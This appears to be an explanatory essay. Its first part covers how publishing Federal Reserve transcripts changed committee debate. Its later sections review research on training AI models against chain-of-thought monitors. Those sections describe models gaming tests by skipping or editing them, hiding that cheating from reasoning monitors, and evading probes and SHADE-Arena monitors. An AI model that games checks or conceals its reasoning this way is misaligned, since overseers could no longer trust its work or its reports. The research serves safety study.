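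Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The transcripts from before 1993 made it possible to test his prediction, because they record 17 years of arguments by people who did not expect outsiders to read them. No such record exists for later meetings, whose transcripts contain only what members were willing to see published.

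### Fewer dissents

The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses these data and finds that members became less likely to voice disagreement with him after 1993. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports a similar change in what members said about the "bias", the direction the committee was leaning for its next decision.

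Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted the dissents of voting members in the same data. They left out 1993 and compared 32 meetings on either side of it:

| Dissents | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Voiced by presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Formal votes by presidents | 19 | 11 |

Members voiced dissent on 15% of occasions in the first period and 8% in the second. Formal dissents fell by 63%, compared with 44% for voiced dissents, although the committee had published its votes throughout. Members who stopped arguing against Greenspan may also have stopped voting against him. Or something unrelated to the transcripts, such as Greenspan's growing authority or a change in membership, may have reduced both kinds of dissent. Swank and colleagues checked whether the decisions had become easier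 and found no sign of it. The committee departed from its previously stated bias at eight meetings in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one.

### Turning speech into themes

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looked beyond dissent to how the whole discussion changed, focusing on the 19 members serving in late 1993 and the four years before and after. In the policy discussion, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but used 30% more words and 45% more numbers. The members seem to have exchanged fewer remarks and read out longer scripts. According to the FOMC's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* web page, staff began lightly editing the transcripts with the 1994 meetings, so some of the change could come from editors removing brief interjections.

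To measure what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and each speech is a mixture of topics:

chance of a word = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the speech × word's probability in that topic)

Suppose "price" makes up 10% of the words in one topic and 1% in another. In a speech that is 70% the first topic and 30% the second, the chance that any given word is "price" is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%. The program searches for the word lists and topic mixtures that would make the actual words in the speeches most likely. Hansen and colleagues had it find 40 topics, which they then labeled themselves, for example "inflation" and "trade".

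They used Meade's notes to identify which topics tended to accompany dissent. From this they estimated the probability that each member was going along with Greenspan at each meeting. They could also measure how many policy topics a member covered and how closely his mix of topics matched the committee's average.

### Newcomers and veterans

The economy also changed after 1993, and members talk about different things in a recession than in a boom. Hansen and colleagues therefore needed a comparison between people at the same meeting. They reasoned that a newcomer has more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of his ability than a colleague who has spent decades at the Fed. If concern for reputation explains the effect of publication, newcomers should change more:

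measure = member + meeting + *b* × experience + *c* × after × experience

"Member" stands for each person's usual way of speaking, and "meeting" for anything that affected everybody at that meeting, including the state of the economy. "After" is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on, so *c* is the change in the effect of each additional year of experience. For numbers used in the economic discussion, *c* was −0.21. A newcomer's use of numbers therefore rose by about 4.2 per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, which is roughly half the earlier average of 8.3.

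The table expresses the other results in the same way, as the change for newcomers relative to such a colleague:

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech on data topics | +24% | no clear change |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −7% | +6% |
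| Estimated probability of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Hansen and colleagues see two effects. In the economic discussion, newcomers used more data and raised topics their colleagues did not, which suggests they had prepared better. Economists call this discipline. The second effect, conformity, appeared in the policy discussion, where members had to react to Greenspan. Newcomers gave their own opinions less often there and kept closer to the group.

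Newcomers' silence is stronger evidence of conformity than the measured drop in dissent. The 3.5% is small, and the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used Meade's record of dissents instead of their own estimate.

The evidence for discipline also has weaknesses. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis on earlier meetings, pretending that the change had come in October 1990. Almost nothing was significant, as one would hope. But newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion still appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. This estimate was too imprecise to be significant, but it is a reason to put less weight on the estimate for the real change. Members might also quote more figures because they look good in a transcript, without understanding the economy any better.

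Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by calculating an influence score, using a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. A member scores highly if his colleagues, especially the influential ones, later take up his topics. After 1993, newcomers' influence on the next meeting's policy discussion rose relative to veterans'. Their relative influence on the whole committee rose by 1% to 6%, and on Greenspan by 2% to 12%, depending on how similarity between topics was measured. Hansen and colleagues concluded that discipline had outweighed conformity, but noted that this does not show that monetary policy improved.

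Conformity could produce part of this result. If the committee discusses similar topics from one meeting to the next, a newcomer who sticks to them will seem to have influenced the next meeting. A second version of the score avoids most of this problem by comparing a member's remarks on the economy with what colleagues said about policy later the same day. On this version, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 2% to 7%, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak. A net benefit is plausible, but the influence scores do not firmly establish it.

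### Doing what looks competent

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) explains why people who want to look competent would hold back their own judgment. Its explanation distinguishes between observing the consequences of an expert's action and observing the action itself.

Suppose a fund manager must choose each year between oil companies and banks, and each does better in half of all years. Half of managers are good and half are bad, and no manager knows which kind she is. A bad manager's analysis is no better than a coin toss. A good manager's analysis is always right in years when oil will do better, but is no better than a coin toss in other years. Analysis that favors oil is therefore a sign of a good manager.

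If investors learn only whether she picked the winner, she does best to follow her analysis, and she is right 62.5% of the time. Now suppose they also see what she picked. If they assume that she follows her analysis, this is how likely they will think it is that she is good:

| | Oil does better | Banks do better |
|---|---|---|
| She picked oil | 67% | 50% |
| She picked banks | 0% | 50% |

Picking oil never hurts her reputation and sometimes helps it a great deal, so she will pick oil even when her analysis favors banks. She will be right only half the time, and investors will learn nothing about her ability because they will realize she always picks oil. They would get better decisions and learn more about her if they saw less of what she does.

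Observing managers' actions does not always make them ignore their analysis. Following it could again be their best choice if good managers also recognized at least three-quarters of the years when banks do better. Prat also shows that managers are less tempted to conform when investors are more likely to see the consequences, because a bad pick then hurts them more. This supports releasing records only after the results are known, as the FOMC does. But the investors in the example always see the results and the manager still conforms, so a five-year delay may not be enough.

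### Where the disagreement went

Members may have responded to publication by taking their objections to Greenspan before the meeting, which is avoidance, or by keeping them to themselves, which is concealment. They may also have disagreed less, perhaps because better preparation led them to the same conclusions. Any of these would reduce the number of dissents in the transcripts.

Greenspan predicted in 1993 that publication would encourage one-on-one talks before meetings. Consistent with this, Swank and colleagues found that voiced dissents fell by 71% among governors, who worked in the same building as Greenspan, but by only 29% among presidents, who worked in other cities. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which policy he favored. Greenspan then began doing this at a Board meeting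 the day before the committee met, which the presidents did not attend. Meyer described the discussion there as "a much truer give-and-take" than the prepared presentations that followed.

Meyer's account is good evidence that real debate took place outside the transcripts. But he joined the Board more than two years after the change, so he could not compare it with earlier practice, and Greenspan may have been visiting governors all along. Private talks also cannot explain everything that changed in the meetings. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan, their main results became stronger, even though the remaining members were presidents, who had much less opportunity to settle matters with him in advance. The committee also roughly follows a federal open-meetings law, which discourages the whole group from meeting informally but doesn't stop two members from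 talking. To settle the question, researchers would need a record of those conversations from before and after 1993, and there is no sign that anyone kept one.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to estimate whether the committee's judgment improved. It fits a model of members' preferences, information and concern for reputation to data from 1970 to 2008, then calculates how members would have behaved with and without publication. In these calculations, publication made governors conform more for the sake of reputation and presidents less. This is consistent with the larger drop in governors' dissents, but hard to reconcile with the stronger results Hansen and colleagues found among presidents.

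Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, mainly because members suppressed their own biases to look competent and impartial. The estimated effect was positive in recessions but negative in booms. These estimates depend on the model's account of which policy was right. The model also assumes that outsiders saw only the committee's overall decision before 1993, when they could also see the votes.

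The Bank of England has tried to get better preparation without losing open debate. When it changed its rules in 2015, its policy committee held two-day meetings, debating freely on the first day and mostly reading prepared statements on the second. The Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues favor this arrangement because members have less reason to conform on a day when they have already made up their minds. However, outsiders cannot compare the reasons members prepared for publication with what they said the day before.

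## Training an AI model against a monitor that reads its reasoning

Members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed how they spoke after Greenspan told them about the transcripts. Researchers at OpenAI showed in March 2025 that an AI model can adapt to a monitor nobody has told it about, if training lowers its score whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. Many safety researchers now argue that developers should not score a model's chain of thought, and this result is the main evidence for that rule.

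### Monitoring a model during training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues began by monitoring what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it was still in training. The model was being trained on programming tasks that required adding features to existing code until every test passed. It found two ways to earn the reward without writing the features. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Training reinforced both cheats until they affected nearly all the tasks.

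The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with instructions to look for cheating. One version saw only the model's actions and final output, while another also read its chain of thought. Both cheats left recognizable commands in the code, so the researchers could use a simple text search as a second measure:

| Share of cheating detected | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
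| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both cheats together | 60% | 95% |

Reading the reasoning did not cause many more false alarms. The text search confirmed 77% of the flags from the version that read the reasoning, compared with 81% of those from the other version. Some of the remaining flags were probably correct too, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the search covered only two kinds.

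The 95% figure may not hold for cheats that a text search cannot recognize. The monitor caught some rarer ones, such as recovering the reference solution from files the developers had forgotten to delete. Baker and colleagues knew of few cheats it had missed, but they had not checked systematically.

The researchers used the flags to find and repair the flawed tasks, and the two cheats quickly became rare. Repairing the tasks removed the opportunity to cheat and did not involve scoring the model's reasoning.

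### Adding the monitor's verdict to the score

Baker and colleagues next trained a less advanced model on tasks where cheating was easy to measure. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. As a second measure of cheating, besides the monitor's judgments, the researchers checked whether the code passed the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one of the original tests.

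When the score depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught almost every cheat.

The researchers then repeated the training, but required the model to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. At first it produced more honest solutions and cheated no more than before. But about a quarter of the way through training, cheating that the monitor missed began to rise quickly. The model cheated less overall than the one trained without this requirement, and it solved more tasks honestly. It still cheated at a significant rate, though, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

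The penalty therefore deterred some of the cheating and led the model to hide almost all the rest. A developer who had only the monitor would have seen the detected rate fall to nearly zero and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), concludes that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehavior.

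Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter. Each model generated up to 32 solutions to each task, and the filter chose the first one the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the model trained without the penalty often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries. These failures would inconvenience a user, but they would alert the developer to the cheating. The model trained with the penalty could always produce a solution the monitor accepted, so the filter hardly changed how often it cheated.

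The experiment made concealment unusually easy, because the monitor could read the reasoning but could not see the edited tests. Baker and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect on reasoning. In a comment discussed in the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy argued that if the monitor had also seen the actions, the model might have found it easier to solve the tasks honestly. The cheats were also simple. A model may have to write out its reasoning to carry out more complicated ones, although Baker and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken as models improve.

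### Two ways to avoid the penalty

The penalty applies only when a model cheats and its reasoning shows it. The model can therefore avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without visible signs in its reasoning. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task, and an attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and, where the penalty applies, the monitor does not flag it:

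| Attempt | Number | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes the tests | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, fails the tests | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning shows it | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning does not show it | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, 60 of the 64 rewarded attempts are cheats, so training makes cheating more common. With the penalty, only six attempts earn a reward, and four of them are honest, so cheating falls at first. But honest attempts pass only one time in ten, while cheats that the monitor misses always pass, so further training will favor undetected cheating unless the model gets better at solving the tasks honestly.

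Nobody has to tell the model about the monitor, because the lower scores convey the same information, as the unexplained changes in pay did in the expense-claim example. The model does not have to intend to hide anything either. Its attempts vary by chance, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

A larger penalty gives the model more reason to stop cheating, but also more reason to hide it. Suppose passing the tests is worth 3 points, an honest failure or a flagged cheat scores 0, and the monitor catches 90% of cheats. Cheating then earns 0.3 points on average, which is still better than failing honestly. If each flag also costs a point, cheating loses 0.6 points (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1), so failing honestly is better. But a cheat that the monitor misses now scores 4 points more than one it catches, up from 3. Sanchirico's detection avoidance principle predicts the same for people.

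### Experiments on open models

OpenAI ran its experiments on its own models and software, which outsiders could not examine. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in models that anyone can download.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, gave a small model programming problems with two visible tests and a hidden one. Code that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden one counted as cheating. They first showed the model examples of cheating so it would explore both cheating and honest solutions. When the monitor's verdict counted toward the score, cheating fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Cheating then returned, but the monitor classified it as honest work.

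*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports the same kind of obfuscation in two settings. In one, the model could solve programming problems honestly. In the other, it could earn the task reward only by cheating. A penalty could not encourage honest success there, so the model could get the full score only by hiding its cheating.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a low monitor score can reveal little about a model's behavior. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. Their monitor estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final code. Settling early can be a sign of cheating, because a program that just returns the answer the visible test expects takes little reasoning to write.

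They tried two versions of this monitor and trained the model three times with each. The three runs differed only in their random starting conditions:

| Monitor | Median monitor score at the end of each run | Cheating in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Checked five points in the reasoning | 0 | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| Checked one early point | 0 | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |

The median score was zero in all six runs, whether the model cheated on about one attempt in ten or nearly every time. The mean score was no more reliable. With the second version, it was lowest in the run with the most cheating. In a single run without a monitor, the model cheated 98.4% of the time.

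Six runs are too few to determine how often such a penalty works, or which version is better. The three runs with less cheating had not collapsed into near-constant cheating by step 120, when training ended, but they might have done so later. Still, the experiment shows that the same monitor score can accompany very different true rates of cheating, even when runs differ only by chance. The researchers had to run the hidden tests to tell these cases apart.

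### Signals inside the network

Hidden tests work for short programs, but developers do not have a reliable test for every kind of misconduct. Another possible check uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is cheating.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that probes still detected a high share of the cheating after the reasoning monitor had stopped detecting it, so the information was still in the network even though the chain of thought no longer showed it. The model's activations during the reasoning and during the answer also became less similar, which fits the idea that the written reasoning no longer reflected what the model was about to do.

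Like the hotel records in the expense-claim example, the probes could provide this check because training had not penalized the model for what they detected.

A probe also has to work under the conditions where developers use it. Zhou and Tao tested one before training and found it moderately good, with a random cheating attempt scoring higher than a random honest one about 78% of the time. During training, however, their software applied the probe at a different point in the text. Its score was practically zero from the first recorded step because of this misplacement, not because the model was concealing its cheating. The model cheated in 95% to 97% of attempts at the end of all three runs.

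Developers could instead include the probe's score in training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with deception probes in a programming environment where models learned to cheat without encouragement. It found three possible outcomes: the model remained honest, it cheated while its activations changed so that the probe no longer responded, or it cheated but produced text that the probe did not recognize as deceptive.

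The activations changed even without a penalty, so the changes were not necessarily a response to being monitored. After training has repeatedly rewarded a model for cheating, the model may no longer represent cheating as deceptive, which would leave a deception probe with nothing to detect. The penalty encouraged only the third outcome, the change in the text. Taufeeque and colleagues show mathematically that this is expected from the usual form of reinforcement learning, which uses the score to make whole attempts more or less likely.

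Honest outcomes became possible when the penalty was large enough and training also strongly discouraged the model from departing from its original behavior. This second restriction limits how far the model can move toward unfamiliar ways of passing the tests. Zhou and Tao applied this restriction only weakly, in a setting where Taufeeque and colleagues had found cheating and evasion to be common, so Zhou and Tao's results may be worse than a more cautious developer would get.

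An earlier experiment at FAR.AI, the organization behind the *Atlas*, suggests that the quality of the detector matters too. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, models trained with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept the model closer to the original. Training against a detector can therefore produce real honesty, but a developer needs another measure to know whether it has.

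### Obfuscation beyond the scored reasoning

Experiments with two small open models suggest that obfuscation can spread beyond the tasks on which developers penalize reasoning, so developers may not be able to monitor a model normally on other tasks. Researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions along with leaked information about which answer would score well, and told them to ignore the information. Training rewarded the models for using it anyway and penalized reasoning that revealed this. The researchers trained the models on three kinds of question, then tested them on a fourth kind and on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief. The models kept giving the kind of answer that training had rewarded, and the monitor flagged almost none of these responses.

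When the researchers removed the special formatting they had used in training, obfuscation carried over to only two of the four kinds of question. The published graphs show the clearest of four training runs. The models also needed little reasoning to find the rewarded answer, so these results may not apply to harder forms of misconduct.

Leaving the reasoning out of the score may not be enough to prevent obfuscation. Zhou and Tao note in their survey of related work that penalizing outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing, including on other tasks. This can happen in two ways. First, the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so changes to how it produces answers can also affect its reasoning, as Baker and colleagues warned. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it. If reasoning that doesn't mention a cheat tends to lead to answers that don't either, rewarding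 those answers will also reinforce that reasoning.

In one experiment, a small open model could reliably solve a puzzle only by reading the answer in the program that checked solutions. Researchers penalized any mention of this program in the model's output but never scored its reasoning. The model kept submitting correct answers, so it must still have been reading the program, but the rate at which a monitor detected this in its reasoning fell to about zero.

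Almost every developer trains models to give answers that look helpful and harmless, so this kind of spillover could be much more common than deliberate scoring of reasoning. But the experiments used narrow penalties on small models, so they don't show how much ordinary training affects the reasoning of a leading model.

Anwar and colleagues found obfuscation even without a penalty on the output. In one of their settings, a flawed scoring program accepted any negative number as the answer to a math problem. In another, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the scoring program accepted any statement with valid syntax, even a meaningless one. In both settings, the monitor became much less accurate when the score depended only on the task, and its accuracy fell further when the score also depended on the monitor's verdict.

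This complicates OpenAI's explanation of why chains of thought are informative. Scoring only the result neither punishes nor rewards honest reasoning. A model can give a negative number without writing out much reasoning, so training does not push it to keep its reasoning connected to its answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues tried to preserve this connection by rewarding it directly. For each attempt, they calculated how much the model's own reasoning helped to predict its output:

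information score = log(probability of the output given its own reasoning / average probability of the output given the reasoning from each attempt at the task)

The researchers used 16 attempts per task. Suppose a program has a probability of 0.5 given the reasoning that came before it, but an average probability of 0.1 across all 16 chains of thought. The ratio is 5, so the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If the model would write the same program whatever its reasoning had been, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. The researchers also adjusted the score for the length of the output and capped it. Nobody has to label attempts as honest or dishonest to calculate the score.

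Adding this reward kept the monitor accurate during training, even though the monitor's verdict still counted toward the score. The model gradually stopped cheating in the programming setting and never started in the math setting. The reward worked less well for the Lean translations, where cheating fell substantially but did not disappear.

The method also reversed some existing obfuscation. Anwar and colleagues further trained the programming model that cheated most after training against the monitor, using the information reward and a penalty for changing its outputs too much. Monitor accuracy recovered to about 79%, the same as before reinforcement learning. Cheating fell below its original level, although this further training did not directly reward honest solutions.

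In a separate test, they trained a larger open model to reason more briefly. Its median chain of thought shrank from 886 to 256 tokens with almost no change in accuracy. But a rating of how much of the necessary reasoning it contained fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The information reward raised the rating to 0.86 but lengthened the median chain of thought to 598 tokens.

Reasoning can predict an output without revealing misconduct. A chain of thought might show which variable names a program will use, for example, but not whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues express this limit as an equation:

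information about the output = information about the misconduct + information about everything else in the output

The total can rise without the first term rising, though in the experiments the monitor usually became more accurate as the total rose. The results also depended on the training settings. In one run, the share of chains of thought that mentioned the model was being evaluated rose from 11.8% to 28.1%, but it fell to 7.2% in another run with a weaker penalty for changing the outputs.

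### Other remedies

To prevent spillover from output penalties, researchers have tried using one network for the reasoning and another for the answer, combined with a change to training that stopped the penalty from influencing the reasoning. In the puzzle experiment, the combination raised the monitor's detection rate from about zero to about 85%, and the model still solved nearly every puzzle. In another experiment, where the model answered questions that came with hints, the combination kept the reasoning informative but reduced the task score almost to zero.

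Developers can also improve the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes three settings in which a small model learned to cheat by overwriting tests, agreeing with users' medical mistakes or inventing biographical facts. Better monitors reduced cheating in the last two settings from between 70% and 100% to zero. In the programming setting, however, models could learn to evade even very accurate monitors. Monitors suppressed cheating better when they gave the model more information to learn from, but models evaded those monitors more often. Including easier problems in training could also reduce cheating, perhaps because a model that can solve a problem honestly gains less from cheating on it.

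### Whether developers should ever score reasoning

OpenAI recommends against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought until researchers understand its effects better. It compares reasoning that isn't scored in training to a private space where a model can think without punishment. Leaving the reasoning unscored may require developers to accept slightly worse models or higher running costs, which Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". Developers also cannot safely train the reasoning to follow their content policies, which they might want to do before showing it to users. OpenAI suggests showing users a summary by a separate model instead.

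*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a stricter position held by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on any technique for analyzing that process. Once developers use such a technique in training, he expects it to stop revealing misbehavior where they most need it to.

The same essay describes a calculation by Matt MacDermott to show what developers could lose. Suppose they try 1,000 ways of training a model, and only 100 produce a model that behaves as they intend. A test passes 90% of these good models and 10% of the 900 bad ones. If the developers discard every model that fails, they are left with 90 good models and 90 bad ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose they penalize models for failing the test during training, and every model learns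 to pass it without otherwise changing. Passing then provides no information, so a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being good, the same as a model picked at random from the original 1,000.

The example assumes that learning to pass the test is much easier than learning to behave well. If it were not, the penalty would produce some more good models, as the penalty in OpenAI's experiment produced some more honest solutions. Using a monitor only to discard models or repair tasks also carries a risk. Baker and colleagues point out that if developers repair only the flaws their monitor finds, models can still exploit other flaws without showing it in their reasoning, and training could slowly reinforce those cheats. They had not seen evidence of this.

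Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues against ruling out a whole class of training methods. Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, points out that all training relies on imperfect substitutes for the behavior developers want, such as their ratings of a model's answers. He thinks experiments should settle whether it is more dangerous to train on reasoning or activations. He writes mainly about research on activations, and he does not claim that developers should already use such methods on their leading models.

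Those who favor scoring some reasoning can also argue that the model in OpenAI's experiment cheated more when its reasoning was left unscored, even though the cheating stayed visible. A developer who can see the problem still has to fix it, and repairing every flawed task may be impossible. A penalty could be worth using if a second measure showed when to stop, because early in training honest solutions increased and cheating did not.

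Some ways of scoring a model's reasoning may not encourage concealment. Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish them by whether reasoning that scores well can still describe what the model must do to get a good result. If the model can earn a reward by cheating, a penalty for mentioning the cheat conflicts with that reward. A rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters does not, because the model can describe a cheat in capitals. A reward for correct steps can even make the reasoning more informative. In their experiments, monitorability fell when the score for reasoning conflicted with the score for results and remained high when it did not. Conflicting scores were also harder to train on, which may explain why some models have not learned to obfuscate under pressure.

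This distinction supports scoring reasoning for clarity, but it helps less against cheating. Developers mainly want to penalize signs of cheating in tasks where they suspect that cheating is rewarded, and those are the tasks where the scores conflict. Using several monitors together might help. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code. When the score included both a code monitor and a reasoning monitor, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed undetected more often.

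Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, says the central issue is whether developers keep a detector they do not train against. If they train on answers, they can still check the reasoning, and if they train on reasoning, they may still be able to check the activations. Training on the activations as well could leave them with nothing reliable to check. Nanda answers that activations allow many different detectors, and one may keep working when another fails. The probes that still detected cheating after a reasoning monitor had failed are some evidence for this, but the model had not been trained against those probes.

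The experiments so far support a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. Developers should not penalize reasoning for revealing misconduct unless they have a second measure, outside the training, that can show whether the misconduct has stopped. For the most serious kinds of misconduct, they rarely have one. Schoen also complains that AI companies tend to assume a useful method is safe until somebody proves it causes obfuscation, when they should have to show first that it doesn't. To follow the rule, a company has to know which parts of its training score the reasoning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have scored it by accident.

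## Reasoning graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

Baker and colleagues penalized a model's reasoning on purpose, to find out what would happen. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had unintentionally let scoring programs see the reasoning of models they later released. In December 2025, Anthropic had added a paragraph to the safety document for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still refrained from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

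Accidentally grading a model's reasoning may do no harm, because the scoring program may ignore the reasoning, or the pressure may be too weak to change how the model reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out afterwards whether their models had become harder to monitor.

### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic reported its error on April 7, 2026, in a document about Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it gave only to selected customers. A technical error had let the code that calculates rewards read the chain of thought in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of scientific and technical problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and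 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes two earlier incidents in which Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

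In August, Anthropic published new estimates, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The table compares them with earlier figures. The earlier figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from a reader who cited Anthropic's safety documents in the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*.

| Model | First reported | Estimate of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | affected, no separate figure | 0.2% |
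| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | much less than Opus 4.7 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | no earlier figure | 2.7% |

Some of the new estimates are lower than the old ones, perhaps because they count only the exposed episodes that Anthropic then used for training. They are also lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them, so Mowshowitz doubts that it has found them all now.

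OpenAI found its errors by building a system that automatically detects when training scores a chain of thought, and running it on past training. Graders, which are language models that read and score transcripts of attempts, had received the reasoning of several recent models. OpenAI described its findings in a post titled *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, and showed Redwood Research an early draft. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

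### Whether the scores depended on the reasoning

Readers of Redwood's article about Anthropic disagreed over whether the company had trained against the chain of thought. One argued that in office work or computer use, the score depends on whether the model completed the task, so its reasoning would not affect the score even if the scoring program could read it. Others replied that Anthropic might have scored these tasks with a model that also judged general conduct, and that such a model would probably score an attempt lower if its reasoning mentioned cheating.

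Anthropic's April document supports the second view for at least some episodes. It says the scoring sometimes included preference models, which are trained to predict which responses people would prefer. An unpleasant remark in the reasoning could easily affect a preference model's score, but not the result of a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total. Anthropic did not report how many of the exposed episodes used preference models, so the 8% figure doesn't show how strong the pressure was.

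In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One warning sign came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor.

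The SHADE-Arena result is weak evidence for this, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors and might have kept secrets better anyway. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is evidence against it. Anthropic exposed far less of Opus 4.8's reasoning, but the comment on Redwood's article reports no significant change in undetected success on SHADE-Arena or in tests of how well a monitor could follow the model's reasoning.

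However, Opus 4.8 might have inherited habits from earlier models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on to imitate transcripts from its predecessors, which had learned from older models. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 in a similar way, it would still have learned some habits that came from earlier errors, even with the error removed from its own training.

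Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview hides information in the exact wording of its reasoning. When researchers replaced the reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved mathematics problems just as well, so it was not relying on information hidden in the wording to solve them. The test could not show whether the model left anything out of its reasoning.

### A score for monitorability

To look for damage, OpenAI used the monitorability score that Guan and colleagues had developed, the product of two shares:

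monitorability score = share of true cases flagged × share of innocent cases left alone

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks and cheats in 100 of them. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 90 of the cheating attempts, along with 18 of the 900 honest ones. It has flagged 90% of the cheating attempts and left 98% of the honest ones alone, so its score is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. If training then taught the model to hide half the cheating the monitor had caught, the monitor would flag 45 cheating attempts and its score would fall to 0.441.

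A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues found that their monitors rarely flagged innocent cases, so the score is usually close to visibility, which is the share of true cases flagged.

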